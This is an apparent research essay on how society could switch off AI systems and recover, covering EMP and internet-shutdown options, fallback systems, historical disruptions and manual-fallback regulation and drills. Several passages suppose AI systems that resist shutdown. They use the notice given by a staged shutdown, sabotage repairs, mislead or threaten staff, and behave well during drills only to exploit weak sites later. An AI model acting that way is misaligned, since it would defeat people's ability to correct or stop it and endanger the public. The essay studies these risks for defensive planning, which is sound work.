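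Each nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The effect on computers is highly uncertain because buildings partly shield the electronics inside them. The power grid might suffer catastrophic damage, so people could lose transformers that take years to replace while many of the targeted computers survived. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate.

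Vermeer argues that such an attack makes sense only if it harms the AI's ability to threaten people more than it harms people's ability to survive and respond. This is the most extreme form of the second requirement, and he doubts that an electromagnetic pulse would meet it.

An internet shutdown would do less physical damage, but industrial controls, finance, public safety, traffic control and military operations all use the internet. The harm would depend on which of these failed and for how long. A shutdown would also only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it before they could safely restore the network, and having to organise that work without the internet would make it much harder.

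The specialised AI tools would probably do the least damage, but they are speculative. One type would copy itself widely and use up computing power so that the rogue AI couldn't have it. People who needed the same computers would presumably lose access too. Vermeer would ideally give this tool an off switch, but treats the switch as optional, partly because recovery might be a secondary concern in such a crisis.

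He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that countries which plan together beforehand could use local measures that do less harm. For example, authorities could cut power to a cluster of data centres instead of a continent if they knew which systems were involved. The less they know, the more they have to switch off, and identifying the systems may be difficult. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible was a key need.

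In Vermeer's scenario, the AI can survive without people to maintain it, so his study is weak evidence of how much harm switching off today's systems would cause. It is better evidence for Wiener's point about the harm of acting late.

### Fallback does not have to be manual

A deliberate shutdown has no obvious end. The NATS staff who typed in flight plans in 2023 only had to keep going until engineers repaired the computer. But people who switch off an AI system because they don't trust it can't simply turn it back on, and building one they do trust could take years. They couldn't get by for that long on manual work at 7.5 per cent of the normal rate.

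People who switch off the AI don't have to do everything by hand. The people of *Erewhon* got rid of only the machines invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they settled on after several years of argument. A real shutdown could also stop at a chosen level of technology. I think this is the best reply to Kaczynski, because people who switch off a machine can usually fall back on the next best one, and they lose only the difference between the two.

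Older software and simpler controllers are the most obvious substitutes. Suppose a warehouse runs at 5 per cent of normal output by hand and 80 per cent with the scheduling program it used before AI. If it worked by hand for a year, it would lose about 347 days' worth of output. If staff got the old program running after ten days, it would lose about 80 days' worth, which would be expensive but which it would probably survive. A waterworks with two days of storage can't wait ten days, so it would need its simpler controller already installed.

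Earlier AI models could take over work that older software can't do. A company that switches off this year's model and goes back to last year's loses perhaps a year of progress, provided somebody has kept the old model and the company hasn't redesigned all its work around the new one. If the company has grown tenfold, it can run ten times as many copies of the old model, given enough computers, whereas it would struggle to find ten times as many clerks. If people have an older model they trust, Karnofsky therefore seems too pessimistic in suggesting that they might get little use out of servers after shutting down misbehaving AI.

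A rival company's AI might do the job even better, though it would need spare capacity. If three suppliers share the work equally and people shut one down, each of the others has to take on 50 per cent more. They might have to turn away less urgent customers for a while.

People can also shut AI down in stages. Suppose a country has 20 regions, and its only specialist team needs a week to move each one from AI to simpler controls. If the country switches off the AI everywhere at once, the first region waits one week for service and the last waits 20, for a total of 210 region-weeks without service. If it switches off the AI one region at a time, each region loses service for only one week, for a total of 20 region-weeks. The work still takes 20 weeks, and the team can use problems in the first region to prepare for the others.

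### When the substitutes fail too

These substitutes are much less useful if they share the fault that led to the shutdown. Suppose people have three, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.1 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that disables all of them, that chance rises to about 5.1 per cent. Adding a fourth substitute exposed to the same flaw would barely change this, but adding one of a different kind could help a lot.

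An earlier model may have the same flaw if developers introduced it before that version, just as a recent backup may contain an intruder who arrived months ago. A rival's model may have it because its developers used similar training methods. Even old scheduling software may fail if it runs on the same cloud service as the AI. As Sienicki and Sienicki put it, the fallback has to be sufficiently independent of the failure it is meant to address. Simple controllers probably come closest, because they don't learn and can't pursue goals, though they can share weaknesses with each other, as Braham's controllers did.

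Coordination between AI systems is a different problem that mainly undermines staged shutdowns and help from rivals. In the example with 20 regions, the systems in the last region get 19 weeks' notice. The notice doesn't matter if the systems are merely faulty, but if they oppose the shutdown and can act together, they could respond in the first week, when 19 regions still depend on them. A rival's AI might also join them, or demand more authority in return for its help.

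The country would do better to install the simpler controls in every region while the AI is still running, and switch off the AI only when they are all ready. Switching everything off at once without this preparation would avoid giving notice, but it would again mean 210 region-weeks without service. The AI systems might notice the preparations, but waterworks commonly buy backup controllers anyway.

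## What do arguments that people would recover assume?

A country can plan its recovery by installing simpler controllers before it switches off its AI. Many people who doubt that a failure could be unrecoverable think people would cope even without such planning, because they have coped with sudden losses before. Their arguments are fairly strong, and some rest on good data. But each assumes that something would still be available after the failure, such as a neighbour whose systems still work, and a correlated automation failure might remove it.

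### Economies adapt

When a service disappears, millions of people who understand their own work start looking for substitutes without anyone having to organise them. A diagram of today's dependencies may therefore overstate the damage, because it leaves out the new arrangements people would soon make.

The usual example is Ireland in 1970, when a staff dispute closed the main banks from the start of May to mid-November. *Money and Credit* (Krueger, 2018) reports that these banks had 640 branches and about 60 per cent of the country's deposits. People kept writing cheques that no bank would clear, so anyone who accepted one was making a loan of unknown length. *The cheque republic* (Norman and Zimmerman, 2016), a post on a Bank of England staff blog, estimates that about ten million cheques worth more than £3 billion changed hands.

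Ireland's 11,000 pubs and 12,000 shops took the place of bank branches, according to Common Dreams (2015). They took in cash every day and exchanged it for cheques, which helped factories pay wages. In his classic study, *Money in an Economy without Banks* (1978), the economist Antoin Murphy found that people could judge the risk of accepting a cheque because they knew a lot about one another's creditworthiness. One publican near Dublin held thousands of pounds in cheques but accepted them only from regulars.

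Later writers disagree about what Murphy found. Norman and Zimmerman report that he saw no evidence of harm to retail sales in 1970, while Krueger reports significant falls in two of the seven months. Horgan, Kenny and Lennard (2026), in *Banks and the Economy*, say that he found sales significantly below their expected level during the several Irish bank strikes. Retail sales did not collapse on any of these readings, but sales figures don't capture all of the harm. In a central bank survey, 60 per cent of firms had moved staff to handling payments. One builder with ten employees said the firm would otherwise have been hiring 30.

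Horgan and colleagues studied an earlier closure, which shut 829 of Ireland's 836 bank branches for three months in 1966. The economy grew by 0.8 per cent that year, against forecasts of 3.5 and 3.8 per cent. A British seamen's strike may explain some of the shortfall, though Irish exports did better than expected. Industries with larger stocks of materials and finished goods tended to maintain their output better. So losing the banks probably did real damage, but far less than one would expect from listing everything that depends on them.

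The Irish adapted to the loss of one service while almost everything else worked. Some smaller banks stayed open, and businesses could use banks in Northern Ireland. People had expected the 1970 closure and withdrawn cash. Shops also accepted British pounds, and the amount in circulation rose from about £5 million to £40 million. Most importantly, people were already used to the substitutes, cash and cheques. Chile, where people make over 80 per cent of transactions by card, would find it harder to adapt.

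Krueger also argues that the arrangement couldn't have lasted much longer. A trader could meet all its obligations when the banks reopened only if

(1 − *f*)*R* + *D* + *C* + *O* ≥ *W*.

Here *R* is the value of cheques the trader has received, *f* is the share that bounce, and *W* is the value of cheques it has written. *D*, *C* and *O* are its bank deposits, cash and available overdraft. If a shop receives and writes the same amount each month, *m*, its reserves cover the bad cheques for

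(*D* + *C* + *O*) / (*f* × *m*)

months. With reserves of £500, cheques of £5,000 a month and 2 per cent bouncing, that is five months. Trust therefore has an endurance time too. About 60 per cent of retailers in the central bank's survey said that, in a much longer closure, they would have accepted the closed banks' cheques only for a limited time, or weren't sure how far they would have gone on doing so.

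*Zero Energy Day* (Gonzales, Ito and Reguant, 2026) used card payments and tax records to measure how much business people did before and after Chile's blackout of February 2025. Card transactions fell by about 35 per cent on the day. Over the next four days people made up nearly half of the loss, which left a net loss of about 18 per cent of a normal day's transactions. Car sales fell by 60 per cent and then recovered most of that. Supermarket sales fell by 25 per cent and recovered less than half, presumably because people don't make up for a missed meal by eating more the next day.

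These figures measure spending, not output. Someone who buys a car on Thursday instead of Tuesday probably buys one that was already at the dealer's. The rebound therefore depended on intact stocks and on an outage short enough for people to wait. If the power had stayed off for a month, dealers and supermarkets would have had little left to sell, and people could not have waited that long for food.

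Operators' choices may have helped as well. In a simple comparison, areas that lost more electricity did hardly any worse: each extra percentage point of electricity lost went with about 0.1 per cent fewer transactions that day. Gonzales and colleagues suspected that operators had restored power first to the places with the most to lose. They re-estimated the effect using differences in restart times that came from the layout of the grid and the type of power station, and it rose to 1.9 per cent. The estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that some of what looks like an economy adapting is the result of skilled staff choosing well where to restore power first.

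### Societies have survived worse

Industry has often recovered within a few years from wars that destroyed cities, killed large numbers of workers and cut countries off from trade. Losing computers sounds less severe than losing buildings, so a society that can rebuild after bombing should be able to restart its pumps.

Western Germany after 1945 is one of the better-measured cases. By common estimates, it ended the Second World War with about a fifth more industrial plant than in 1936, because wartime investment had exceeded the bomb damage. But its industrial output in 1946 was only about a third of what it had been in 1936, and it didn't pass the 1936 level until around 1950.

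This is good evidence that an industrial society can recover from a very deep fall. But most of the machines had survived and the workforce was skilled, and output still fell by about two-thirds before the recovery. Equipment and skills were not enough while problems with transport, fuel, food and money made one another worse. Damaged railways couldn't move enough coal, factories and power stations ran short of it, and hungry miners dug less. Money was nearly worthless until a currency reform in 1948, so firms had little reason to sell what they made. The occupying powers also restricted some industries.

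Germany also received American and British food shipments, which supported its rations, and later American aid for reconstruction. Its workers had always run most of their machines manually, so they didn't have to rediscover how. A country today might have equally sound equipment but far fewer people who could use it without computers.

The fighting had also stopped. In the last winter of the war, bombers kept returning to rail yards as crews repaired them, and coal piled up at the mines while factories went without. After the surrender, some of the same railway workers got the network moving again. An accidental automation failure would be more like the period after the surrender, but if AI systems kept attacking repairs, conditions would be closer to those of that last winter.

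Sienicki and Sienicki reasonably conclude that past disasters show neither that people will always recover nor that permanent loss is inevitable.

### Some places would keep working

It would be hard to make all automation fail everywhere at once, because utilities buy equipment from different makers in different decades. The method used in the Braham attack worked only on certain controllers. Large parts of the world also depend much less on automation. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied civilisational collapse for the Forethought Foundation, guessed in 2020 that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers. She found it extremely difficult to think of a catastrophe that would affect every region equally. The places that escaped could feed themselves and then help the rest.

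The first part of this is convincing. Whether those places could rescue anyone else depends on how much they can spare, which nobody seems to have worked out. By a rough estimate, they could probably send little food, some equipment and a surprising amount of skill.

Sub-Saharan Africa grows about 150 million tonnes of cereals a year for about 1.2 billion people. That is about a third of a kilogram per person a day, roughly half of what someone living on grain alone would need, and the region already imports more grain than it exports. If a billion people in less automated regions ate 5 per cent less and sent the food they saved elsewhere, they could feed about 50 million others, but they would go hungry themselves.

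The places most likely to survive an automation failure are largely different from the places most able to help others afterward. The large grain exporters mostly farm with big machines. In a good year, Australia exports around 25 million tonnes of wheat, enough to keep nearly 100 million people alive on 0.7 kg a day. Hungry people abroad would therefore depend more on whether Australia's automation survived than on whether some much poorer country came through untouched.

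Equipment has a similar problem. Less automated regions could send hand pumps, ox ploughs, small generators and older lorries. A hand pump that lifts 1,000 litres an hour for ten hours a day supplies about 670 people with 15 litres each a day. A city of a million would need about 1,500 pumps, each with its own well, which would be a big drilling project even in normal times. Those regions would have few large transformers to spare.

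Skilled people are probably the best thing to send, because they can teach others. One airliner could carry 200 people who know how to plough with oxen or run a small waterworks without computers. In the earlier retraining example, 50 teachers were enough to train a whole sector within a year, provided their trainees could also teach. But the skills have to suit the equipment. A mechanic who has kept an old diesel pump going for 20 years may not be able to do anything with a pump whose only controls are on a screen.

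Help also has to arrive in time. A country with several months of food in store can wait the weeks a grain ship takes to cross an ocean, but a town with two days of water needs help from within about a day's drive. Help from unaffected countries on another continent could therefore prevent a famine but would arrive too late for many people who need water, insulin or dialysis. Those people depend on nearby towns having escaped the failure, and those towns may well have bought their controllers from the same contractor.

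### Collapse would not be permanent

Even if help came too late for most people, the survivors might eventually rebuild. Rodriguez has made this case in the most detail. Survivors would start with food in shops and storage, which would give at least some of them time to learn to farm. They would have tools, vehicles and books that early farmers lacked. They would live in many scattered groups, so a drought or epidemic that destroyed one group might not reach the others.

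The philosopher William MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Past societies have recovered from terrible losses, and survivors would inherit domesticated crops, machines they could take apart, and libraries. They would also know that an industrial society is possible, which nobody knew before the first one. MacAskill's main worry is that people have already burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach, which a society rebuilding its industry might need.

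Rodriguez's calculations show how much the scattered groups matter. Suppose four billion survivors form 400 groups of ten million, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is

0.99⁴⁰⁰,

or just under 2 per cent. She warns that the true risk is higher if the same thing can harm many groups. For example, if there is also a 10 per cent chance of an enemy that could find and destroy every group, the total risk is at least 10 per cent, however many groups there are.

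This argument is about extinction and rebuilding, and it allows for an enormous number of deaths. In one of Rodriguez's scenarios, half the world's people die but infrastructure and the climate are unharmed. She doubted that food, water, power and government would then fail everywhere. If they did, she expected fighting over supplies to kill at least 97.5 per cent of the four billion survivors, leaving between 10 and 100 million people. She still considered extinction exceedingly unlikely.

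That death toll may be too high for an automation failure. It rests partly on one or two hours of research into conflict, and she did not check whether her figures for food stocks included animal feed, which would feed many more people. Studies of smaller disasters also find that people mostly cooperate, though people in those disasters can usually expect help. Even a death toll far below hers would be enormous, but it would be compatible with eventual recovery.

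The emphasis on eventual recovery comes partly from a moral argument. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that extinction would be much worse than the deaths of 99 per cent of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* gives this as a reason to care whether survivors would rebuild. People who mainly want to know whether their own town would survive the failure need a different estimate.

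In a rougher draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez estimated how long rebuilding would take if survivors fell all the way back to hunting and gathering. Her best guess was 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range was 1,000 to 33,000. She put the chance of eventual recovery at between 97 and 99.99 per cent. The method is simple. She took the yearly chance of natural extinction to be 1 in 870,000, based on how long humans and their close ancestors have survived. The chance of lasting *t* years is then about

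exp(−*t* / 870,000).

This gives 99.99 per cent for 100 years and about 96 per cent for 33,000 years, close to her lower figure.

The high percentages therefore rest on the assumption that people will rebuild unless a natural disaster kills them first. They leave out a society that survives but stays poor permanently. When Rodriguez published the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong. She had also come to think lasting stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming harder for a very long time. The estimate also leaves out AI systems that still control factories and mines and don't want people to build new ones.

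Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a writer who calls a catastrophe existential has to explain both why people couldn't preserve what they needed and why they couldn't restore it later. Most predictions of permanent industrial collapse fail this test because they describe only the first year.

The claim that people would never recover is easier to defend for a loss of control than for an accident. After a loss of control, the AI systems might still be running, repair themselves, and notice and stop any serious attempt to replace them. Each of those claims needs its own evidence, but together they would at least explain why waiting wouldn't help. After an accident, there is no obvious reason that recovery would stay blocked.

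### Adoption is slow and resilience can be built

Perhaps people will never become so dependent on automation that they can't recover from its failure. Organisations usually take a long time to reorganise their work around a new technology, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, so they would have decades to notice their dependence and prepare for a failure.

This view comes largely from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in 2025. In slides on the same work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. He thinks society has work to do on catastrophic risks but is on track, and he advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote the spread of AI.

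Narayanan and Kapoor have since separated two claims that readers had treated as one, in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They expect gradual effects on jobs because AI spreads slowly, but their case on misuse rests on resilience. They urge heavy investment in resilience and warn that governments may otherwise have to take more burdensome and less effective measures. They prefer resilience, which spreads defences across society, to restricting who can have AI, which relies on a single chokepoint. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that they should have made it clearer that resilience also matters for more diffuse risks.

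Arguments that people would recover assume that governments and companies will use the available time well, not that recovery will happen by itself. Most businesses could still manage without AI in late 2026, which gives these arguments some support, though AI companies have quickly come to rely on it.

Slow adoption can also leave fewer workers who have ever done the work by hand. In the earlier example of a workforce with 40-year careers, suppose the industry automates its sites at a steady pace. If this takes five years, about 94 per cent of staff will have done the work by hand by the time the last site changes over. If it takes 30 years, only about 63 per cent will have. A slow transition gives people more time to write procedures and keep hand switches, but if they don't use that time, the industry will have less of the old skill to fall back on once every site depends on the new system.

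The advice to promote AI while improving resilience is reasonable if resilience keeps pace with adoption. But a company earns money from automation this year and may never need its fallback, so it has more incentive to automate than to maintain the fallback. Separate defences can also share a weakness, as a hundred towns' emergency plans would if each began with a call to the same contractor.

Narayanan and Kapoor focus mostly on misuse by people and consider catastrophic misalignment much more speculative. Many of their defences should work fairly well if they are right, but if they are wrong, people would be trying to build resilience with help from the systems they might later need protection from.

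### Which assumptions would hold?

The table compares an accident, which leaves AI systems broken or switched off, with deliberate action, in which capable AI systems keep opposing the recovery. Preventing mass deaths in the first year requires nearly everything on this list. Eventual rebuilding requires the least, because over generations survivors could manage without outside help or much intact equipment.

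| Assumption | Where the arguments rely on it | After an accident | After deliberate action by AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside help | Irish banks, German reconstruction, unaffected regions | Holds if a capable region escapes; fails if the failure is worldwide | Doubtful, because the systems could disrupt ports and communications or demand authority in return for help |
| Intact equipment | Irish banks, Chile, most of German industry | Mostly holds, though furnaces and smelters may be damaged by stopping | Uncertain; the systems may protect what they need and wreck or lock the rest |
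| Skilled staff | All the arguments about recovery within a few years | Holds for work automated recently; weakens as veterans retire | Staff keep their skills, but the systems could mislead, threaten or recruit them |
| Time | Chile's short outage, Irish trust, shipments of food, gradual adoption | Often holds for food; may fail within days for water and some medicines | Weaker, because each act of sabotage lengthens the restart while stocks run down |
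| No opponent | All of them, though building resilience can allow for human attackers | Holds | Fails, unless other AI systems restrain the attackers, as Ngo thought they might |

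## What would keep manual fallback working, and at what cost?

Trained staff and manual controls are available after a failure only if someone has kept paying for them, and most companies have a financial reason to stop.

### Why companies let it lapse

Suppose, with invented figures, that an Australian fuel distributor sells 500 million litres a year at a profit of one cent a litre, or A$5 million. The ability to deliver fuel without its computers costs it A$1 million a year in extra staff, drills and hand-operated pumps. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a failure that would otherwise stop deliveries for weeks. If that happened, the fallback would save the company A$20 million and its customers another A$180 million.

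The fallback costs A$1 million a year and prevents an average of A$2 million in annual losses. But only A$200,000 of those losses would fall on the company, so it would be A$800,000 a year better off without the fallback. A rival that has already dropped its fallback can charge 0.2 cents less per litre, or A$100,000 less on a contract for 50 million litres, and the buyer probably can't tell which supplier has a fallback.

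The company would willingly pay for the fallback only if it expected such a failure at least once every 20 years, but for the country the fallback is worth having even if the failure comes once in 200 years. A manager who scraps it will usually look right, because there is a 90 per cent chance of no such failure in the next ten years.

The company has another reason to keep manual fallback, because it could take its rivals' customers if they all stopped at once. But the government might cap its prices, and the refinery that supplies it might have stopped too.

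A water utility has no competitor to undercut its prices, but it may need a regulator's approval before it can charge customers for the cost. *Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program* (2026), from Australia's Department of Home Affairs, gives this as one reason operators take up voluntary measures unevenly, along with old equipment and a shortage of suppliers. The department adds that a precaution's benefits are hard to value because nobody can observe the incidents it prevented.

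If every distributor had to keep a fallback, none could gain by dropping it, and a driver who buys 1,000 litres a year would pay A$2 more. The government could also pay the company the missing A$800,000. Either way, somebody has to check that the fallback works, because the company still saves money by neglecting it.

NATS's estimate of £10.75 million a year for extra flight-plan typists is one of the few published figures for the cost of maintaining manual fallback.

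### What governments advise

CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, written with the FBI, EPA and Department of Energy, advises operators to practise running industrial systems by hand and to routinely test their backups and standby systems.

Australia's advice is more demanding. *CI Fortify* (2025), from the national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), encourages operators to be able to cut their vital systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while still delivering critical services. Controllers inside the isolated network keep running, so this is not the same as losing automation. But staff would probably have to do by hand any automated task that crosses the boundary, such as passing orders from the office to the plant. Operators should also be able to rebuild the isolated systems completely, using spare equipment and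 tested offline backups.

A more detailed guide from ASD's ACSC (2026) and international partners came out on 28 July, the day after the attack on Braham. It tells operators to find out which other essential services depend on them and set a target for each, in units such as megawatts or gallons a day. It also tells them to plan to disconnect in stages, starting with remote workers' access, and to keep a paper copy of the plan.

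CISA launched its own version in May 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency wants operators to prepare for weeks to months in isolation and to practise switching to manual operation. CISA also wants them to assume that phones, internet and vendors will be unreliable and that attackers already have some access to their industrial networks.

The advice that deals most directly with AI is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, by CISA and ASD's ACSC with agencies from five other countries. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They say any process that uses AI should be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control, and operators should decide in advance how badly the AI has to perform before they switch. They also say large language models "almost certainly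 should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. They suggest negotiating with vendors for the ability to turn AI features off, which is sensible because some equipment now comes with AI built in.

### Which of this is binding?

None of that advice is binding. CISA has started to assess how well operators could work in isolation, but only in a pilot covering those that take part. Its regional offices, which are central to the assessments, have lost many staff. Alger (2026) reported in September, in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, that the agency would also roll back services for critical infrastructure after budget cuts. In *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, the law firm Crowell & Moring says it thinks the advice could still count in later insurance disputes or litigation.

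In 2019 the US Congress passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, a law on simpler controls for the grid, as part of the annual defence bill. Its sponsors had noticed that Ukrainian crews could still close breakers by hand after the 2015 attack. The law required the Department of Energy to set up a two-year programme at the national laboratories to evaluate analogue, purpose-built and physical controls for the most critical equipment. An analogue relay, for example, has no software for an attacker to change. Utilities took part voluntarily, and the law neither required them to install these controls nor gave federal agencies new power to regulate them.

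Australia has gone further, with new rules that took effect on 10 June 2026 for nine kinds of infrastructure, including electricity, gas, liquid fuel, water and freight. According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Security of Critical Infrastructure*, operators have until June 2028 to set up a process for keeping the service available while they rebuild critical systems. They must also identify the longest outage they could accept. By June 2027 they must address the risk that new technology they deploy, presumably including AI, could make the service less reliable.

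The Department of Home Affairs had concluded that guidance alone was unlikely to produce consistent improvement. However, an operator might satisfy the new rules with spare computers and no manual operation. Hospitals, food and grocery suppliers, and payment systems remain under older, less demanding rules.

Enforcement also looks fairly weak. The maximum penalty for a company is generally A$330,000, less than half the amount the fuel distributor in the example saves each year by having no fallback. Mondaq reports that an independent review criticised the underlying law's "weak enforcement posture". The government has since proposed that operators get independent assurance of their risk programmes and send it to the regulator, according to MinterEllison's *Doubling down*.

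State rules on water plants are narrower but more concrete. Wisconsin, for example, requires manual overrides at some unattended plants. An inspector can check whether a switch exists much more easily than whether anyone on the night shift could run the plant with it.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Financial firms in Britain and the EU already have binding duties to plan for disruption and test their plans, and these duties cover AI. But Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that many firms probably check whether an AI system is fair and accurate without asking how they would manage if they lost it.

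Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Under this rule, human oversight counts as a safeguard only if the firm has people who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to stay able. If the firm has shut down the old process or let it decay, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the AI as impossible to replace, even if the fallback is documented.

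A bank that answers customers with an AI assistant has a fallback if it keeps a call centre large enough to take over. It loses that fallback if it later cuts the staff because the call centre is quiet. A bank that replaces its rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model and deletes the rules loses its fallback immediately. Shelby suggests maintaining a set of rules, which would be a fallback, though not a manual one.

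The rule is a proposal rather than law, and Shelby has tested it only on invented examples. It is still a good way to judge official advice, because an operator could write an excellent isolation plan but have nobody who can carry it out.

Another 2026 proposal is that institutions should prove they can run for 72 hours without AI, within agreed error limits, using the staff and tools they have that week. The argument for this uses an imagined exercise at a chemical plant, where staff expect to steady a distillation column in 15 to 30 minutes but take much longer because newer operators don't know the normal manual settings and have never run the column without the AI. No plant has reported such a result, but Casner's pilots had similar trouble once they lost the instruments that kept track of things for them.

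### What a 72-hour test could measure

The table applies the idea to a small waterworks. The pass marks are illustrative.

| Measure | What to record | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What makes staff switch to manual, and who can decide | The operator on shift can switch alone if a hand test of the water disagrees with the screen |
| Time to stable manual control | Time from the trigger until pressure, tank level and chemical doses have stayed in range for an hour | 2 hours |
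| Output | Water delivered, as a share of normal | 50 per cent |
| Error rate | Wrong or missed actions per 100, compared with normal operation | No more than 2, and no unsafe water reaches customers |
| Staff drilled | Share of operators who have run the plant by hand in the past year | Everyone who ever works alone |

The trigger for manual fallback has to catch worsening answers as well as outages. Shelby notes that a model can keep answering on time while its answers get steadily worse, and an alarm that detects only outages would miss this. Staff need some independent way to check the answers, even if it is only a pressure gauge and a chlorine kit.

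Speed and output partly make up for each other. Suppose a tower holds *S* days of normal use, residents use a share *d* of normal, and the plant produces nothing for the first *h* days. To keep the taps running for *T* days, manual output as a share of normal has to be at least

(*d* × *T* − *S*) / (*T* − *h*).

If the water tower starts with two days' supply and water use stays normal, a plant that takes an hour to start manual operation needs 34 per cent of its normal output to maintain supply for 72 hours. If starting takes 12 hours, it needs 40 per cent. To last the three months in *CI Fortify*, it needs 98 per cent, because two days of stored water cover little of that period. A plant could therefore pass a 72-hour test and still be far from ready to switch off its automation permanently.

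One drill also can't show that errors are rare. If staff make no mistakes in 100 actions, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. Managers would need to combine results from many drills, and include night shifts and new staff rather than test only the best crew.

Three days is long enough to test handovers because it spans nine eight-hour shifts. Braham's two public works employees would each have to work 36 of the 72 hours. To pass, a town that small would need an agreement with its neighbours or a plant simple enough to leave unattended overnight.

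### Celestial navigation in the US Navy

An organisation that has lost a skill has to rebuild it before it can pass any test. In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy dropped its course on celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. According to press reports, it brought back some teaching in 2015, partly out of concern that attackers could disrupt GPS.

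The new lessons took only about three hours per student. With roughly 1,000 graduates a year, that is about 3,000 hours of students' time, or about a year and a half of one person's full-time work. The equipment is cheap, since a navigator needs little more than a sextant, an accurate clock and printed tables.

The delay was more serious. Nearly two decades of classes had graduated without the course. The first class to get the new lessons graduated in 2017, and its officers will typically not command a destroyer until the mid-2030s. Three hours of lessons is also only an introduction, and a navigator needs regular practice at sea to fix a ship's position to within a mile or two.

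Celestial navigation was easy to restore because the stars had not changed and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. Teachers and textbooks were therefore available. A factory that has scrapped its manual controls would have to buy new ones before anyone could practise.

### Drills can cause accidents

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster happened during a test of whether, if the plant lost power, a slowing turbine could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. Staff had disabled some safety systems for the test. The reactor's design was badly flawed, so this is an extreme case, but switching a working plant into an unfamiliar state is always somewhat risky. Isolation also adds risks. ASD's ACSC warns that isolated systems miss security updates and that staff may bring in malicious software on the portable drives they use to move data.

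Manual work can also be less safe than automation even when it goes to plan. NATS expected staff to make too many typing errors, and Spain's operators operated their reactors too slowly. But practice takes little time. If staff run a plant by hand for one eight-hour shift a month and make errors ten times as often as the automation does, total errors over the year rise by about 10 per cent. That increase would be acceptable at many waterworks but not in a busy air traffic control centre, which should use a simulator instead. Waterworks can limit the risk by starting with one pump at a quiet time of day and leaving the automatic safety shutdowns on.

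### One site at a time

A plant can pass every drill and still fail when its neighbours fail too. Suppose a contractor with six engineers has promised each of 40 utilities that an engineer will arrive within a day. The promise will hold for any utility that tests it alone. If all 40 fail together, 34 will get no engineer on the first day.

ASD's ACSC expects operators to compete for vendors, fuel, chemicals and incident responders in a crisis, and advises them to check that their contracts give them priority. A priority clause helps one utility, but the contractor can't put all 40 utilities first. A regulator could find the problem without running a drill by asking contractors how many customers they have promised to help at the same time.

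Joint exercises would reveal problems that nobody had thought to ask about. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a volunteer project to help small operators cope with AI-enabled attacks, suggests a "Day Without Internet" drill in which those operators work manually. If all the utilities in a region held the drill on the same day and agreed not to call outside contractors, they would learn much more than from separate drills. They could keep the automation on standby in case something went wrong.

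Even a regional drill would not show how people would cope with AI systems that opposed them. Such a system might cooperate during the exercise and later use what it learned about the weakest sites. Organisers could have a team play the opponent by sending false readings and fake instructions from head office, and keep the detailed results on paper.
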